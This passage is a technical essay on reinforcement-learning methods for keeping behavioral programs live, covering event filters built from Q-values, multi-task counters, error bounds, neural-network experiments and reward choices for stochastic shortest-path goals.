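The courier that can idle for five steps before receiving an undeliverable parcel is a counterexample. At the start, both of its options pass, with sums of about −0.651 and −0.590. If the arbiter picks idling, the first four idle steps pass too. At the fifth idle state, the only event left is the parcel's arrival, which fails because its Q* is −1. An arbiter that must choose an event will let the parcel in, and the tag will stay on forever. The program had a live run at the start and the arbiter had exact values throughout, but the arbiter still had an even chance of taking the wrong branch.

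The test is flawed because a T* below 1 guarantees only one more untagged step, whereas a live run must have infinitely many. The automaton filter avoids this problem by keeping the program within reach of a cycle that repeatedly clears every tag.

If every untagged state has at least one event that passes, the arbiter never runs out of events to permit, because a tagged state reached through a passing event always has a path of passing events to an untagged one. The ordinary courier meets this condition because it can always idle at the depot or stay at the customer's door. A program that forces tasks on the agent may not meet it. If it doesn't, the designer can delete any event that leads to a state with nothing permitted, recompute the values and repeat until no such states remain. If this deletes the initial state as well, the program has no live run.

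### Programs with infinitely many states

Yaacov's definitions allow infinitely many states, but the last step of the proof requires the number to be finite. Earlier rules for proving that a program with random choices stops with probability 1 also typically required finiteness, according to *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (2017).

A print queue shows what goes wrong without it. The queue's must-finish tag is on whenever jobs are waiting. One event prints a job, and two others each add a job. However long the queue is, the program could print everything and clear the tag, so all three events always pass. But when the arbiter chooses uniformly, the queue grows with probability 2/3 and shrinks with probability 1/3, so it may never empty.

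Let q be the probability that a queue with one job ever becomes empty. The next event either prints the job, with probability 1/3, or adds another, with probability 2/3. If it adds one, the queue must shrink by one job twice, which has probability q². So q = 1/3 + (2/3)q², whose solutions are 1/2 and 1, and q is the smaller one. Each time a job arrives at an empty queue, there is an even chance that the queue will never be empty again. The probability that the run is live is therefore zero.

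The queue is an example of a random walk, a number that changes by a random amount at each step. *Disproving (Positive) Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Term Rewriting via Random Walks* (2026) sets out the general pattern. A walk that tends to move away from its exit has a positive probability of never ending, while one that tends to move towards its exit ends with probability 1 and in a finite expected time. If only one event added a job, the walk would be balanced. The queue would become empty again with probability 1, but the expected wait would be infinite.

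### How the arbiter chooses

A filter alone is enough for a safety requirement. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) restates the known result that, in safety games without chance, a player wins if it never moves from a winning position to a losing one, and that this restriction rules out no winning strategy. A filter alone cannot guarantee liveness, because *wait* passes the test in the hall every time and an arbiter could pick it forever.

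Random choice prevents this, but it does not have to be uniform. The proof works whenever each passing event has a probability above some fixed minimum. If the probabilities can shrink toward zero, the guarantee may fail. Suppose a task needs a single event to finish, and the arbiter picks this event with probability 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on. The probability that it never picks the event is (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)..., which is about 0.29.

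Even with uniform choice, the wait can be very long. Suppose a robot is in a corridor of 20 tagged states, where one event moves it forward, the other sends it back to the beginning, and both events always pass. The robot gets out only when the arbiter chooses the forward event 20 times in a row, which takes 2²¹ − 2 steps on average, or about two million. If the arbiter instead took the event with the highest Q* whenever the tag was on, the robot would leave in 20 steps. A designer who cares about delay may prefer this and return to random choice once the tag is off, but the program can then no longer produce every live run.

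### Values that are only nearly right

The test depends on a strict inequality, so small errors matter. If the courier's tag is on and the delivery will take 100 steps, the best event has a Q* of 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.00003. An event that makes delivery impossible has a Q* of 0. A learner that overestimates the 0 by 0.0001 will let the robot into a trap, and one that underestimates the 0.00003 by as much will forbid the delivery. Raising the discount factor γ to 0.99 helps because it increases the best event's Q* to about 0.37.

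Standard Q-learning has a more specific difficulty with events that lead straight from an untagged state into a trap. Their true value is −1. If the learner's estimate starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards the target at each update, it is −1 + 0.9^n after n updates. This approaches −1 but, in exact arithmetic, never reaches it, so the event passes however long training lasts. In a deterministic program, the learner can replace the old estimate completely at each update, which gives exactly −1 after the first visit. Otherwise the designer has to raise the threshold slightly above −1. The higher threshold also rules out tasks that take too long, because starting a task that takes k steps, with nothing to do afterwards, has a value only γ^k above −1.

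When tags are initially off, the estimates can also err in the other direction. Every event in a tagged state starts with an estimate of 0, so none passes until the learner has experienced a refund and the value has spread back to that state. The rule is therefore unsuitable for choosing events during early training. Yaacov learns the values before applying the rule, and attributes the remaining failures in one example to inaccurate estimates.

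### Random outcomes

Behavioral programs have deterministic transitions, but the courier's MDP does not. When outcomes are random, T* is an expected share, and any chance of clearing the tag brings it below 1. Live runs therefore still pass at every step, but passing no longer means that the task can be finished with certainty.

In the hall, the running total is −1 and the three actions have these values at γ = 0.9:

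| Action in the hall | Q* | Running total + Q* | Chance of a permanent trap on this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| drive | 0.9375 | −0.0625 | 0 |
| stairs | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| wait | 0.844 | −0.156 | 0 |

All three sums are above −1, so the stairs pass the test despite the 10 per cent chance of a fall. They would pass even if the robot fell 999 times in 1,000. Once the robot has fallen, the test correctly rules out every action in the stuck state, but by then the robot cannot recover.

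A robot that picks uniformly among the three actions delivers with probability (0.6 + 0.9)/3 = 0.5 at each step in the hall and falls with probability 0.1/3, so it loses one parcel in sixteen. If it must keep returning for more parcels, its chance of completing twenty deliveries is just over one in four, and its run is live with probability zero.

Raising the threshold does not solve the problem, because Q* falls with delay as well as with danger. In the table, *wait* is harmless but has a lower value than the stairs. If driving worked only 30 per cent of the time, its value would fall to 0.867, and any threshold that excluded the stairs would exclude driving too. With γ close enough to 1, the values of driving and waiting would rise above 0.9 again, but how close depends on the transition probabilities.

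A sound filter has to look at every possible outcome of an action. Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo (2024), in *Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control*, give one for games that combine chance with an opponent. An MDP is the special case without the opponent. Their algorithm for Büchi conditions first uses nested loops, similar to those for almost-sure reachability, to find the states from which the player can almost surely keep returning to a marked state. It then forbids every move that may lead out of this set. When they discuss how to extract a strategy, they mention that the player can choose uniformly among the remaining moves.

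For the courier with a *return* action, the set is again the depot, the hall and the delivered state, so the filter forbids the stairs and the lift. In the hall, the robot then chooses between driving and waiting, and delivers with probability 0.3 at each step. But this filter requires a list of the possible transitions, which the reward was supposed to make unnecessary. The values in Q* cannot replace that list.

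Sometimes a designer accepts some risk of failure, either by choice or because no policy succeeds almost surely. In *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games*, Baier, Cauquil and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that has to reach a factory and then maintain its machines infinitely often. A safe path always gets it there, while a risky one leaves it stuck forever with probability 0.5. If a success probability of 0.75 is enough, the robot need not always take the safe path.

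Their method gives each state a number between 0 and 1 that limits the probability of ending up stuck from there. The stuck state has 1, the factory has 0, and the places where the robot chooses its path have 0.25. The robot may choose as it likes, as long as the expected number after its move is no higher than the number before it. If it takes the risky path with probability p, the expected number is 0.5p, so p can be at most 0.5.

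The same calculation works in the courier's hall if the robot has one parcel to deliver and the designer accepts a 5 per cent chance of losing it. The hall gets the number 0.05 and the delivered state gets 0. If the robot takes the stairs with probability p and otherwise drives, the condition is 0.1p + 0.4 × 0.05 × (1 − p) ≤ 0.05, which allows any p up to 0.375. Waiting forever also satisfies the condition, since the number never rises. Baier and colleagues therefore add a second set of constraints that require the robot to take certain actions infinitely often if it keeps having the opportunity.

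If the robot has to return for another parcel after every delivery, the delivered state can no longer have the number 0. Its number must be at least as high as the hall's, because the number may not rise on the way back to the hall. If p is above 0, taking the stairs then raises the expected number unless the hall's number is already 1. The robot can therefore have a guaranteed chance of delivering forever only if p is 0.

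## Several tasks, large state spaces and approximate values

A robot with two customers can deliver parcels all day and still fail one of them. Suppose one customer is at a north door and the other is at a south door, and the depot always has another parcel for each. Both must-finish tags are on at the depot. At the north door, only the south tag is on, and at the south door, only the north tag is on. From either door the robot returns to the depot, where both tags are on again.

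If the robot always goes north, it clears a tag on every second step, but the south customer never receives anything. Computer scientists call this starvation. The run satisfies G F (¬tag_north ∨ ¬tag_south), which requires only that some task keeps finishing. A live run must satisfy the stronger formula G F ¬tag_north ∧ G F ¬tag_south.

Requiring all tags to be off at the same moment, again and again, is stronger still. The difference matters in Yaacov's test case, Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. Each box has a tag that is on whenever the box is not on a target. In an open room with one target, a player can produce a live run without solving the puzzle by forever pushing two boxes onto the target in turn. A designer who wants the puzzle solved needs a single tag that turns off only when every box is on a target.

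### A separate value for each task

Yaacov's rule, which tests every event separately for each task, works well for the two-door robot. When γ is 0.9, going north from the depot has a value of about 0.526 for the north task and 0.426 for the south task. Adding each task's running total, which is −1 for both, gives about −0.474 and −0.574, so going north passes both tests. By symmetry, so does going south. An arbiter that picks between them at random almost surely serves both doors infinitely often.

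The proof that permitted runs are almost surely live has a gap when there are several tasks. For one task, the proof relies on a path of permitted events that clears the tag. With two tasks, the path that clears one tag may include an event that fails the other task's test.

Suppose a robot is in the hall with two parcels and enough battery for one delivery. If it delivers the north parcel, the south parcel can never arrive, so this event has a value of 0 for the south task and fails. Delivering the south parcel fails for the same reason. Waiting uses no battery and has a value of 0.9 for each task, since either parcel could still go out on the next step, so it passes with a sum of −0.1 for both. The arbiter therefore waits forever, choosing only permitted events.

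No live run was possible from the hall, but one may have been possible earlier. If the robot could have charged its battery at the depot before picking up the parcels, the rule would have permitted it either to charge or to leave uncharged. The proof works if every state that the arbiter can reach through permitted events still has a live continuation. The rule permits every event in that continuation, so each of these states has a permitted path that clears all the tags, and random choice almost surely takes such paths again and again.

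### Waiting for the tasks in turn

There is an exact way to turn several tasks into one, which *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive* mentions under its usual name, degeneralisation. It adds a counter to the program's state. For n tasks, the counter takes the values 0 to n and works as follows:

- At 0, it moves to 1 on the next step.
- At i, it waits until the program enters a state where task i's tag is off, then moves to i + 1, or back to 0 if i is the last task.

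The counter returns to 0 infinitely often exactly when the run is live. If every tag is off infinitely often, the counter never stays at one task forever. If some tag stays on forever, the counter eventually reaches that task and stops there. For example, when the two-door robot only ever goes north, the counter stops at the south task because the south tag never turns off.

The designer can now replace all the tags with one that is off when the counter is at 0 and on otherwise. The reward, event-selection rule and theorem for a single task then apply to the enlarged program. Starting the counter at 0 meets the theorem's assumption that the tag is off initially. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) describes a broader version of this idea, the reward machine, which is an automaton that tracks the relevant part of the agent's history so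 that ordinary learning algorithms can handle a reward that depends on the past.

The single-task rule can still leave some states with no permitted events, as it does when the robot has too little battery. The repair is again to delete the events that lead to those states, which here rules out leaving the depot uncharged.

With n tasks, the counter multiplies the number of states by at most n + 1. A program with a million states and ten tasks grows to at most 11 million states, and the learner needs one table of values for all of them. Keeping separate values for each task would need ten tables of a million states each, which is almost as much memory. Since the designer knows how the counter moves, the learner can use each observed step to update the values for every position of the counter.

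The main drawback is delay, because the agent gets a refund only after a full round. If ten tasks take ten steps each and the agent does them one after another, the refund comes after 100 steps. With γ = 0.9, its discounted value at the start of the round is only about 0.00003 of its full value.

### Adding the rewards together

In *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive*, Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss add up the tasks' rewards and learn one Q* for the total, without a counter. They do not prove that this keeps every task alive, but it is convenient because standard learning algorithms expect a single reward. bppy, a Python library for behavioral programming, also sums the threads' rewards by default, according to its documentation, *Learning a BProgram as a gym environment*.

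The paper gives neither a threshold nor a discount factor for the summed reward. The single-task threshold of −1 no longer works. Suppose two tags are on, so the running total is −2, and both refunds will arrive ten steps later. When γ is 0.9, the sum is −2 + 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about −1.30. This is below −1, so the test would reject an event that leads to a live run. The table compares this with other outcomes, assuming that no new tasks arrive.

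| What happens to the two tasks (γ = 0.9) | Running total + return | Live run? |
|---|---|---|
| Both finish after ten steps | −1.30 | yes |
| One finishes at once, the other never | −1.00 | no |
| One finishes after ten steps, the other never | −1.65 | no |
| Neither ever finishes | −2.00 | no |

No score threshold can separate the live run from the others, because a run that finishes one task immediately and starves the other scores higher than a run that finishes both late.

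A threshold of −1 prevents some errors. A tag that stays on forever adds a penalty of 1 on its own, so an event can pass only if some continuation clears every tag at least once more. But the test also rejects many live runs. Two tasks that finish together pass only if they take at most six steps at γ = 0.9, or 68 at γ = 0.99. With ten such tasks, the limit at γ = 0.99 is ten steps.

If the designer lowers the threshold to −n for n tasks, every live run passes, since the penalty for each task is less than 1. But an event then passes whenever at least one tag can still be switched off. The robot with too little battery could deliver the north parcel and leave the south one undelivered forever.

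For the two-door robot, the summed reward contains no information about starvation. The robot receives +1 whenever it reaches either door and −1 whenever it returns to the depot, so always going north has the same return as alternating between the doors, for every discount factor. More training on this reward alone cannot teach the robot to prefer one policy to the other.

Replacing the discounted return with a long-run average would not help either, although *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* argues that discounting is often a poor fit for continuing tasks. The running total stays between −2 and 0, so the average reward per step tends to 0 for every run.

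### How much error the rule can tolerate

Exact values take more computation to find as the number of states grows. On a Sokoban board with 20 free squares, the player and one box can be arranged in 20 × 19 = 380 ways. With two distinguishable boxes there are 6,840 arrangements, and with three there are 116,280. In the thesis, Yaacov used standard Q-learning to learn values for several small boards. The estimates reached the optimal values after a short training session, and no evaluated run got stuck.

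In the later paper, Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss compared the running times of the automaton and MDP methods on 20 random Sokoban boards with one to three boxes, both for a single requirement and for several. They also added noise to Q* and counted the live runs among 1,000 samples. Noise matters in Sokoban because one wrong push can trap a box in a corner permanently. A neural network's errors may be harder to tolerate than random noise because the network often makes similar errors in similar states, so it may wrongly reject every event on the only route to a target.

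An event that cannot clear the tag has a value of 0. For a task 100 steps from its end, raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 widens the gap between 0 and the value of an event that can still clear the tag. But a higher γ also lets errors build up.

Suppose each update of the values is wrong by at most δ. An update adds this error to γ times the error already in the next state's value. In the worst case, the long-run total error E therefore satisfies E = δ + γE, so E = δ/(1 − γ). The rule is guaranteed to distinguish the two events only if their values differ by more than 2E, since one estimate may be too low and the other too high.

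| γ | Value of the better event, 100 steps from the end | Worst-case error | Largest tolerable δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 10δ | 0.0000015 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 100δ | 0.0018 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 | 1,000δ | 0.00045 |

For a task k steps from its end, the largest tolerable δ is γ^(k−1)(1 − γ)/2. This is highest when γ = 1 − 1/k, so γ = 0.99 is the best choice for a task that takes 100 steps. The threshold must also lie between the two estimates, so with errors of this size the designer has to raise it above −1 by at least E.

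### Neural networks on the single-lane bridge

Yaacov also tested the rule with values from neural networks. A red car has to cross a narrow bridge infinitely often, while one, two or three blue cars keep crossing in the other direction. If cars from both sides enter at the same moment, they block each other forever. The program prevents the red car from entering when a blue car is already on the bridge, but the learner has to discover when to wait so that they don't enter simultaneously. The cars' positions are real numbers, so a table can't hold one row per state.

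Yaacov compared three versions of deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the values. The plain version is a deep Q-network (DQN). Double DQN aims to reduce overestimation of the values, and prioritised replay trains more often on experiences that the network predicted badly. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the cars did not block each other.

| Blue cars | Training events | Random choice, no filter | DQN | Double DQN | Prioritised replay |
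|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 67.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 million | 54.6 | 99.4 | 86.2 | 91.4 |
| 3 | 10 million | 42.4 | 87.7 | 82.1 | 82.9 |

The filter prevented most of the failures that occurred under random choice. But even with a hundred times as much training as in the one-car case, at least 12 per cent of the runs with three blue cars ended in a blockage. Yaacov attributes these failures to inaccurate values. The experiment had only one liveness requirement, so conflicts between tasks cannot explain the blockages.

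A success rate for finite runs also overstates how well the rule meets a requirement to cross infinitely often. With two blue cars, the DQN's failure rate was 0.6 per cent. If a car faced the same risk in every later stretch of the same length, its chance of getting through a hundred stretches would be about 55 per cent, and its chance of continuing forever would be zero.

### A single policy for billions of states

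For the largest programs, Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that trains a policy directly by gradually making rewarded actions more likely. They masked events the program did not allow, so the network could never choose them. They trained it on enlarged versions of the level crossing, with up to an estimated 11.6 billion states, and measured the median time to convergence over 20 repetitions. PPO can handle programs of this size because it learns from simulated runs without listing every state.

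The experiment does not test the event-selection rule or its theorem, because PPO trains a policy to maximise the reward instead of filtering events. Here the resulting policy is deterministic, so it picks one event in each state. Since the program is also deterministic, the policy produces only one run. The policy therefore fixes the order of the trains, which the must-finish tag was supposed to leave open.

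Maximising the summed reward can also favour starvation. Suppose two tags are on, and the agent can either finish both tasks after ten steps or finish one at once and make the other impossible. At γ = 0.9, the return is 0.70 for the first option and 1 for the second. Finishing both has the higher return only when γ is above about 0.933. Convergence to a high return therefore does not prove that every task finishes.

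A designer can check this policy without building the automaton if the policy's choices depend only on the program's current state. Because there are finitely many states, the run must eventually return to a state it has already visited, and it then repeats the same loop forever. The run is live exactly when each tag is off in at least one state of that loop. The check needs only the states on this run, even if the program has billions of others.

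## Choosing a reward for a task that must be finished once

The must-finish reward charges the agent for taking a task on, so an agent that maximises it may never start. For a task that has to be finished just once, a designer can choose among three simpler rewards:

- 1 on arrival at the goal and 0 otherwise, without discounting
- −1 on every step until the goal, without discounting
- 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor γ below 1

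The table gives the optimal action values in the hall for a courier with one parcel to deliver. The values for the step cost are expected numbers of steps, so lower is better. An episode is one training attempt, and some training software ends it as soon as the robot falls.

| Reward | drive | stairs | wait | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on arrival, no discounting | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | drive or wait |
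| Cost of 1 per step, even after a fall | 1.67 | infinite | 2.67 | drive |
| Cost of 1 per step, a fall ends the episode | 1.4 | 1 | 2 | stairs |
| 1 on arrival, γ = 0.9 | 0.9375 | 0.9 | 0.844 | drive |
| 1 on arrival, γ = 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.9 | 0.45 | stairs |

### A reward on arrival, without discounting

A run that reaches the goal has a return of 1 and any other run has a return of 0, so a policy's expected return is its probability of reaching the goal. Maximising expected return therefore maximises the chance of finishing in every MDP, including those where no policy is certain to finish. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) uses the same reward, written as a cost of −1 on arrival, to find dead ends, which are the states from which the lowest total cost is 0.

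The trouble starts when a program chooses actions by their values. In the hall, *wait* ties with *drive*, so the robot may wait forever.

The values themselves can also go wrong, as *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, 1991) showed with a small example. In the courier version, the robot is in a room where it can either hand over the parcel, which brings a reward of 1 and ends the task, or walk into a second room, from which it can only come back. Both rooms have a true value of 1 but, as in the annexe, the equations have other solutions, here any larger number shared by both rooms. If a program starts with estimates of 5, it will learn that handing over the parcel is worth 1, but no update will lower its estimate of 5 for walking on, so the robot will walk back and forth forever.

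Starting from 0 avoids this error in an exact calculation, but not always in learning. Suppose the robot uses Q-learning and is in the annexe, where it can take the stairs or wait. Its estimate for the stairs fluctuates around 0.9. Each time it waits, its estimate for waiting moves towards the larger of the two estimates, so it never falls. After a lucky series of deliveries, the estimate for the stairs might be 0.95 and the one for waiting might rise to 0.93. When the estimate for the stairs drops back to 0.9, waiting looks better, and a robot that always chooses the action with the higher estimate stays in the annexe forever.

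If the values are exact, the robot can avoid endless waiting by choosing at random among the actions that share the highest value. Its run almost surely ends up repeating some set of states. If these states have a value above 0, an optimal policy can reach the goal from them using only best-valued actions, and random choice would eventually follow the same path. So the run almost surely ends at the goal or in dead ends, where the value is 0. Since best-valued actions keep the expected value constant, the chance of ending at the goal equals the value at the start.

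Learned values rarely tie exactly, so they need a different remedy. Palasamudram and colleagues collapse each maximal end component and find the best actions that lead out of it. They then treat the states with these actions as temporary goals, so the robot heads for an exit instead of circling inside. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, 2012) wait until the values settle, then build a graph of all the actions that currently look best. If the graph shows that a trap has made the values wrong, they change those values and continue updating. A designer can also avoid the problem by penalizing delay.

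### A cost for every step

Reaching a goal at the lowest expected total cost is known as the stochastic shortest path problem. Eaton and Zadeh first studied it as a problem of pursuit, in which a pursuer tries to intercept a randomly moving target as quickly as possible. For an MDP with finitely many states and actions, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis require that

- the agent stays at the goal forever, at no cost
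- at least one policy is proper, meaning that it reaches the goal almost surely from every state
- every improper policy has an infinite expected cost from at least one state.

Under these conditions, they prove that some optimal policy is proper. They also prove that the optimal costs are the only solution of the equations

x_s = min over a of [c(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · x_s′], with x = 0 at the goal,

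where c(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s. Repeated updates converge to this solution from any starting values, so a bad initial estimate can't survive as it did in the two rooms.

A policy that picks a minimising action in every state is also proper. If the agent starts in state s and follows this policy for t steps, the expected cost so far plus the expected value of the state it has reached equals x_s. The state values are bounded, so the expected cost cannot grow without limit as t increases, whereas under an improper policy it would do so from at least one state. The robot can therefore break ties between minimising actions arbitrarily.

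With a penalty of 1 on every step, the third condition holds automatically, because an improper policy has some chance of incurring the penalty forever. The designer only has to check that a proper policy exists. In the hall, the expected number of steps when driving satisfies x = 1 + 0.4x, which gives 1.67, and waiting first adds another step. The stairs have an infinite expected penalty because one robot in ten never finishes. Even if driving worked only one time in a thousand, it would take 1,000 steps on average, so its expected penalty would be lower than that of the stairs. The designer therefore doesn't need to know the transition probabilities to choose the reward.

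Other costs can break the third condition. Suppose the courier's only cost is energy, and waiting uses none. Waiting forever then has zero cost, making it the lowest-cost policy. Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, find that when cycles have zero or negative cost, an improper policy may be optimal and repeated updates may not converge to the optimal costs. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (2020) describes their remedy of adding a small positive cost to every step. Proper policies remain proper, and every improper policy now has infinite cost from some state.

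Strictly, the courier's MDP fails the second condition, since no policy can deliver from the bottom of the stairs. Kolobov and colleagues show that, if the starting state is known, it is enough that some policy reaches the goal almost surely from there and that every policy that fails to do so has infinite cost from there. A program that updates every state will still never converge, because the cost of the stuck state grows without bound. Heuristic search avoids this by updating only the states reachable under the policy that currently looks best. As the cost of the stuck state grows, that policy stops using the stairs, and the search stops visiting them.

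### When failure is unavoidable or ends the episode

In the annexe, taking the stairs and waiting forever both have an infinite expected cost, so the step cost does not favor the stairs over waiting. Kolobov and colleagues compare this to planning an ascent of Mount Everest. If the climbers regard death as infinitely costly and every route carries some risk of it, every plan has an infinite expected cost and the planner cannot rank them.

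If a fall ends the episode, the designer has the opposite problem, because falling stops the per-step penalty. The stairs then always take one step, whether the robot arrives or falls, while a robot that always drives takes 1.67 steps on average. The optimal policy takes the stairs, and would do so even if the robot fell 999 times in 1,000, because even an action that always wrecked the robot in one step would earn the same reward.

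A penalty D for falling can correct this. The expected total penalty for taking the stairs is then 1 + 0.1D, so driving is better if D is above about 6.7. If driving worked only one time in a hundred, D would have to exceed 990. In general, D must be larger than the number of extra steps on the safer route divided by the reduction in risk, so the designer again needs to know something about the transition probabilities.

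A penalty D for dead ends can also make a state look worse than a dead end even though the agent can still reach the goal from it. Kolobov and colleagues describe a state whose only action leads to the goal with a small probability ε and otherwise to a dead end. If the action costs ε(D + 1), the expected cost from this state is ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε, which is higher than D however large D is.

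Their solution is to let the agent give up for a fixed penalty, D. It stops in any state where the expected cost of continuing is at least D. They prove that when D is high enough, the optimal policies maximise the probability of reaching the goal. When D is lower, the agent may abandon a task it could finish. For example, suppose a robot can deliver only by driving repeatedly, and each attempt has a cost of 1 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. The robot will give up when D is 500, even though it would almost surely succeed if it kept driving.

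Another approach is to first maximise the probability of finishing, and then consider cost only among the policies that achieve this maximum. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) gives an example of why the order matters. From the starting state, one action costs 1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.9. The other earns 1 and leads to a dead end with probability 0.9. With the remaining probability of 0.1, either action leads to the same intermediate state, where a further step costs 1 and ends at the goal or the dead end with equal probability.

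| | Costly action | Paying action |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of reaching the goal | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Expected total cost | 1.1 | −0.9 |

Minimising total cost selects the action that fails 19 times in 20, because the dead end has zero cost and the robot collects some reward on the way there. A rule that compares the probabilities of finishing before it compares costs selects the higher-cost action instead.

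Teichteil-Königsbuch compares policies with the same probability of success by the average cost of their successful runs only, which is about 1.05 for the costly action. This average is finite for every policy that has some chance of success, even if costs continue forever in a dead end. In the annexe, taking the stairs at once and taking them after a wait both succeed with probability 0.9, but waiting adds steps, so this second criterion rules it out. The update equations for finding an optimal policy require positive costs, which a cost of 1 per step satisfies. Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017), in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, later reported speed-ups of up to tenfold over earlier methods for problems with dead ends.

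The designer has to compare probabilities first. If the designer minimised only the average number of steps in successful runs, the courier's best score in the hall would be 1. Taking the stairs achieves this score, but so does driving once and then waiting forever if the attempt fails, a policy that delivers only six parcels in ten.

*Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) studies this kind of average, taken over the runs that reach the goal. One motivating question is how long a program can take on average, given that it terminates. Methods that consider only policies that succeed almost surely cannot answer this if every policy has some chance of failing.

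Their introductory example shows what happens when an agent maximises such an average. With probability 1/2, the agent reaches the goal with a reward of r without making any choices. Otherwise it enters a state where it can go straight to the goal for no reward or gamble. A gamble is equally likely to earn a reward of 1 and return the agent to the same state, or to end in failure. Going straight to the goal guarantees success but gives a conditional expected reward of only r/2. Gambling until it fails raises this to r, because the runs that would have lowered the average now fail and are excluded from it.

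The best policy gambles r + 2 times and then goes to the goal. When r is 1, it gambles three times, with a conditional expected reward of about 1.22 and a success probability of 0.5625. The agent therefore has to count its gambles, and the right number depends on r, a reward on a branch it can no longer reach. An ordinary action value cannot represent this choice because it depends only on the present state and what can happen next. Baier and colleagues also prove that deciding whether the best conditional reward exceeds a given threshold is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. The measure is useful for describing a policy's successful runs, but a designer should not train on it alone.

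### A reward on arrival, with discounting

Discounting makes waiting less valuable than acting and keeps every value finite, but it can also make an agent prefer a faster route that is less likely to arrive. Suppose arrival earns a reward of 1. One route arrives at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise never, while another always arrives but takes 10 steps longer. Their expected returns are 0.9 and γ^10, so the sure route has the higher return only if γ is above 0.9^(1/10), or about 0.9895. Its return is about 0.904 at γ = 0.99, but 0.817 at γ = 0.98.

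The threshold rises as the sure route gets longer or the risk gets smaller:

| Risky route's chance of arriving | Sure route 10 steps longer | 100 steps longer | 1,000 steps longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9330 | 0.99309 | 0.999307 |
| 0.9 | 0.9895 | 0.99895 | 0.999895 |
| 0.99 | 0.9990 | 0.99990 | 0.999990 |

The designer would have to set γ above 0.99999 to keep the agent from taking a 1 per cent risk to save 1,000 steps.

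We can also think of discounting as the chance that the customer cancels the order after any step, with probability 1 − γ. The discounted return is then the probability that the parcel arrives before the customer cancels. At γ = 0.98, the chance of a cancellation during 10 extra steps is 18 per cent, more than the 10 per cent risk on the fast route. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) uses this kind of reduction to turn a discounted MDP into a stochastic shortest path problem in which every policy is proper. Each run almost surely ends, but it may end with a cancellation instead of a delivery.

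If every action has only one possible outcome, any γ between 0 and 1 works. The agent then cannot reach the goal sooner by accepting a risk of never reaching it, and its best policy takes the shortest path to the goal whenever one exists.

Discounting the step cost removes its advantage over the arrival reward. A robot that arrives on its nth step accumulates a cost of 1 + γ + ... + γ^(n−1) = (1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ), and one that never arrives accumulates 1/(1 − γ), which is only 10 at γ = 0.9. Minimising the expected cost is the same as maximising the expected value of γ^n, so the optimal policies are the same as those for the discounted arrival reward.

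The two rewards differ if a fall ends the episode. The robot then avoids the remaining step penalties, which makes falling attractive again. Ending the episode doesn't affect the arrival reward, because the robot would receive nothing after a fall even if the episode continued.

### No discounted reward works for every MDP

If the designer must fix the reward and γ without knowing the transition probabilities, no choice of the two is guaranteed to avoid these thresholds, even with γ very close to 1. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that, for some sets of states and actions, every discounted reward has transition probabilities under which an optimal policy for that reward does not maximise the chance of reaching the goal.

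The counterexample has two routes. The risky route reaches the goal at once with probability p and otherwise leads to a dead end. The slow route leads to a waiting room, from which the robot moves to the goal with probability e at each step. For any e above 0, a robot that takes the slow route almost surely reaches the goal.

With a reward of 1 on arrival, the slow route's expected return is γe/(1 − γ + γe), because the robot needs one step to enter the waiting room. If p is 0.9 and e is 0.01, this return is about 0.50 at γ = 0.99 and 0.91 at γ = 0.999, so only the higher discount factor favors the slow route, which is the right one. But if e is 0.001, the return at γ = 0.999 falls to about 0.50, and the risky route again has the higher return. The same happens for any γ the designer chooses if e is small enough.

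The proof extends this to any other reward. Since rescaling doesn't change which policies are optimal, Alur and colleagues assume that every reward is between 0 and 1. They then choose the probabilities as follows:

1. Begin with p = 1 and e = 0. The risky route always arrives and the slow one never does, so a correct reward must give the risky route a higher return, by some margin m.
2. Choose a step t late enough that all rewards from then on add up to at most m/2 after discounting.
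3. Make e positive, but so small that the robot is almost certainly still in the waiting room at step t. Until then, its run looks the same as one that never arrives, so the slow route's expected return rises by at most m/2 plus a tiny amount.
4. Lower p slightly below 1, by so little that the risky route still has the higher expected return.

Now the slow route arrives almost surely and the risky route does not, but an agent that maximises the reward takes the risky route. The argument holds even if the reward depends on the whole history of the run so far.

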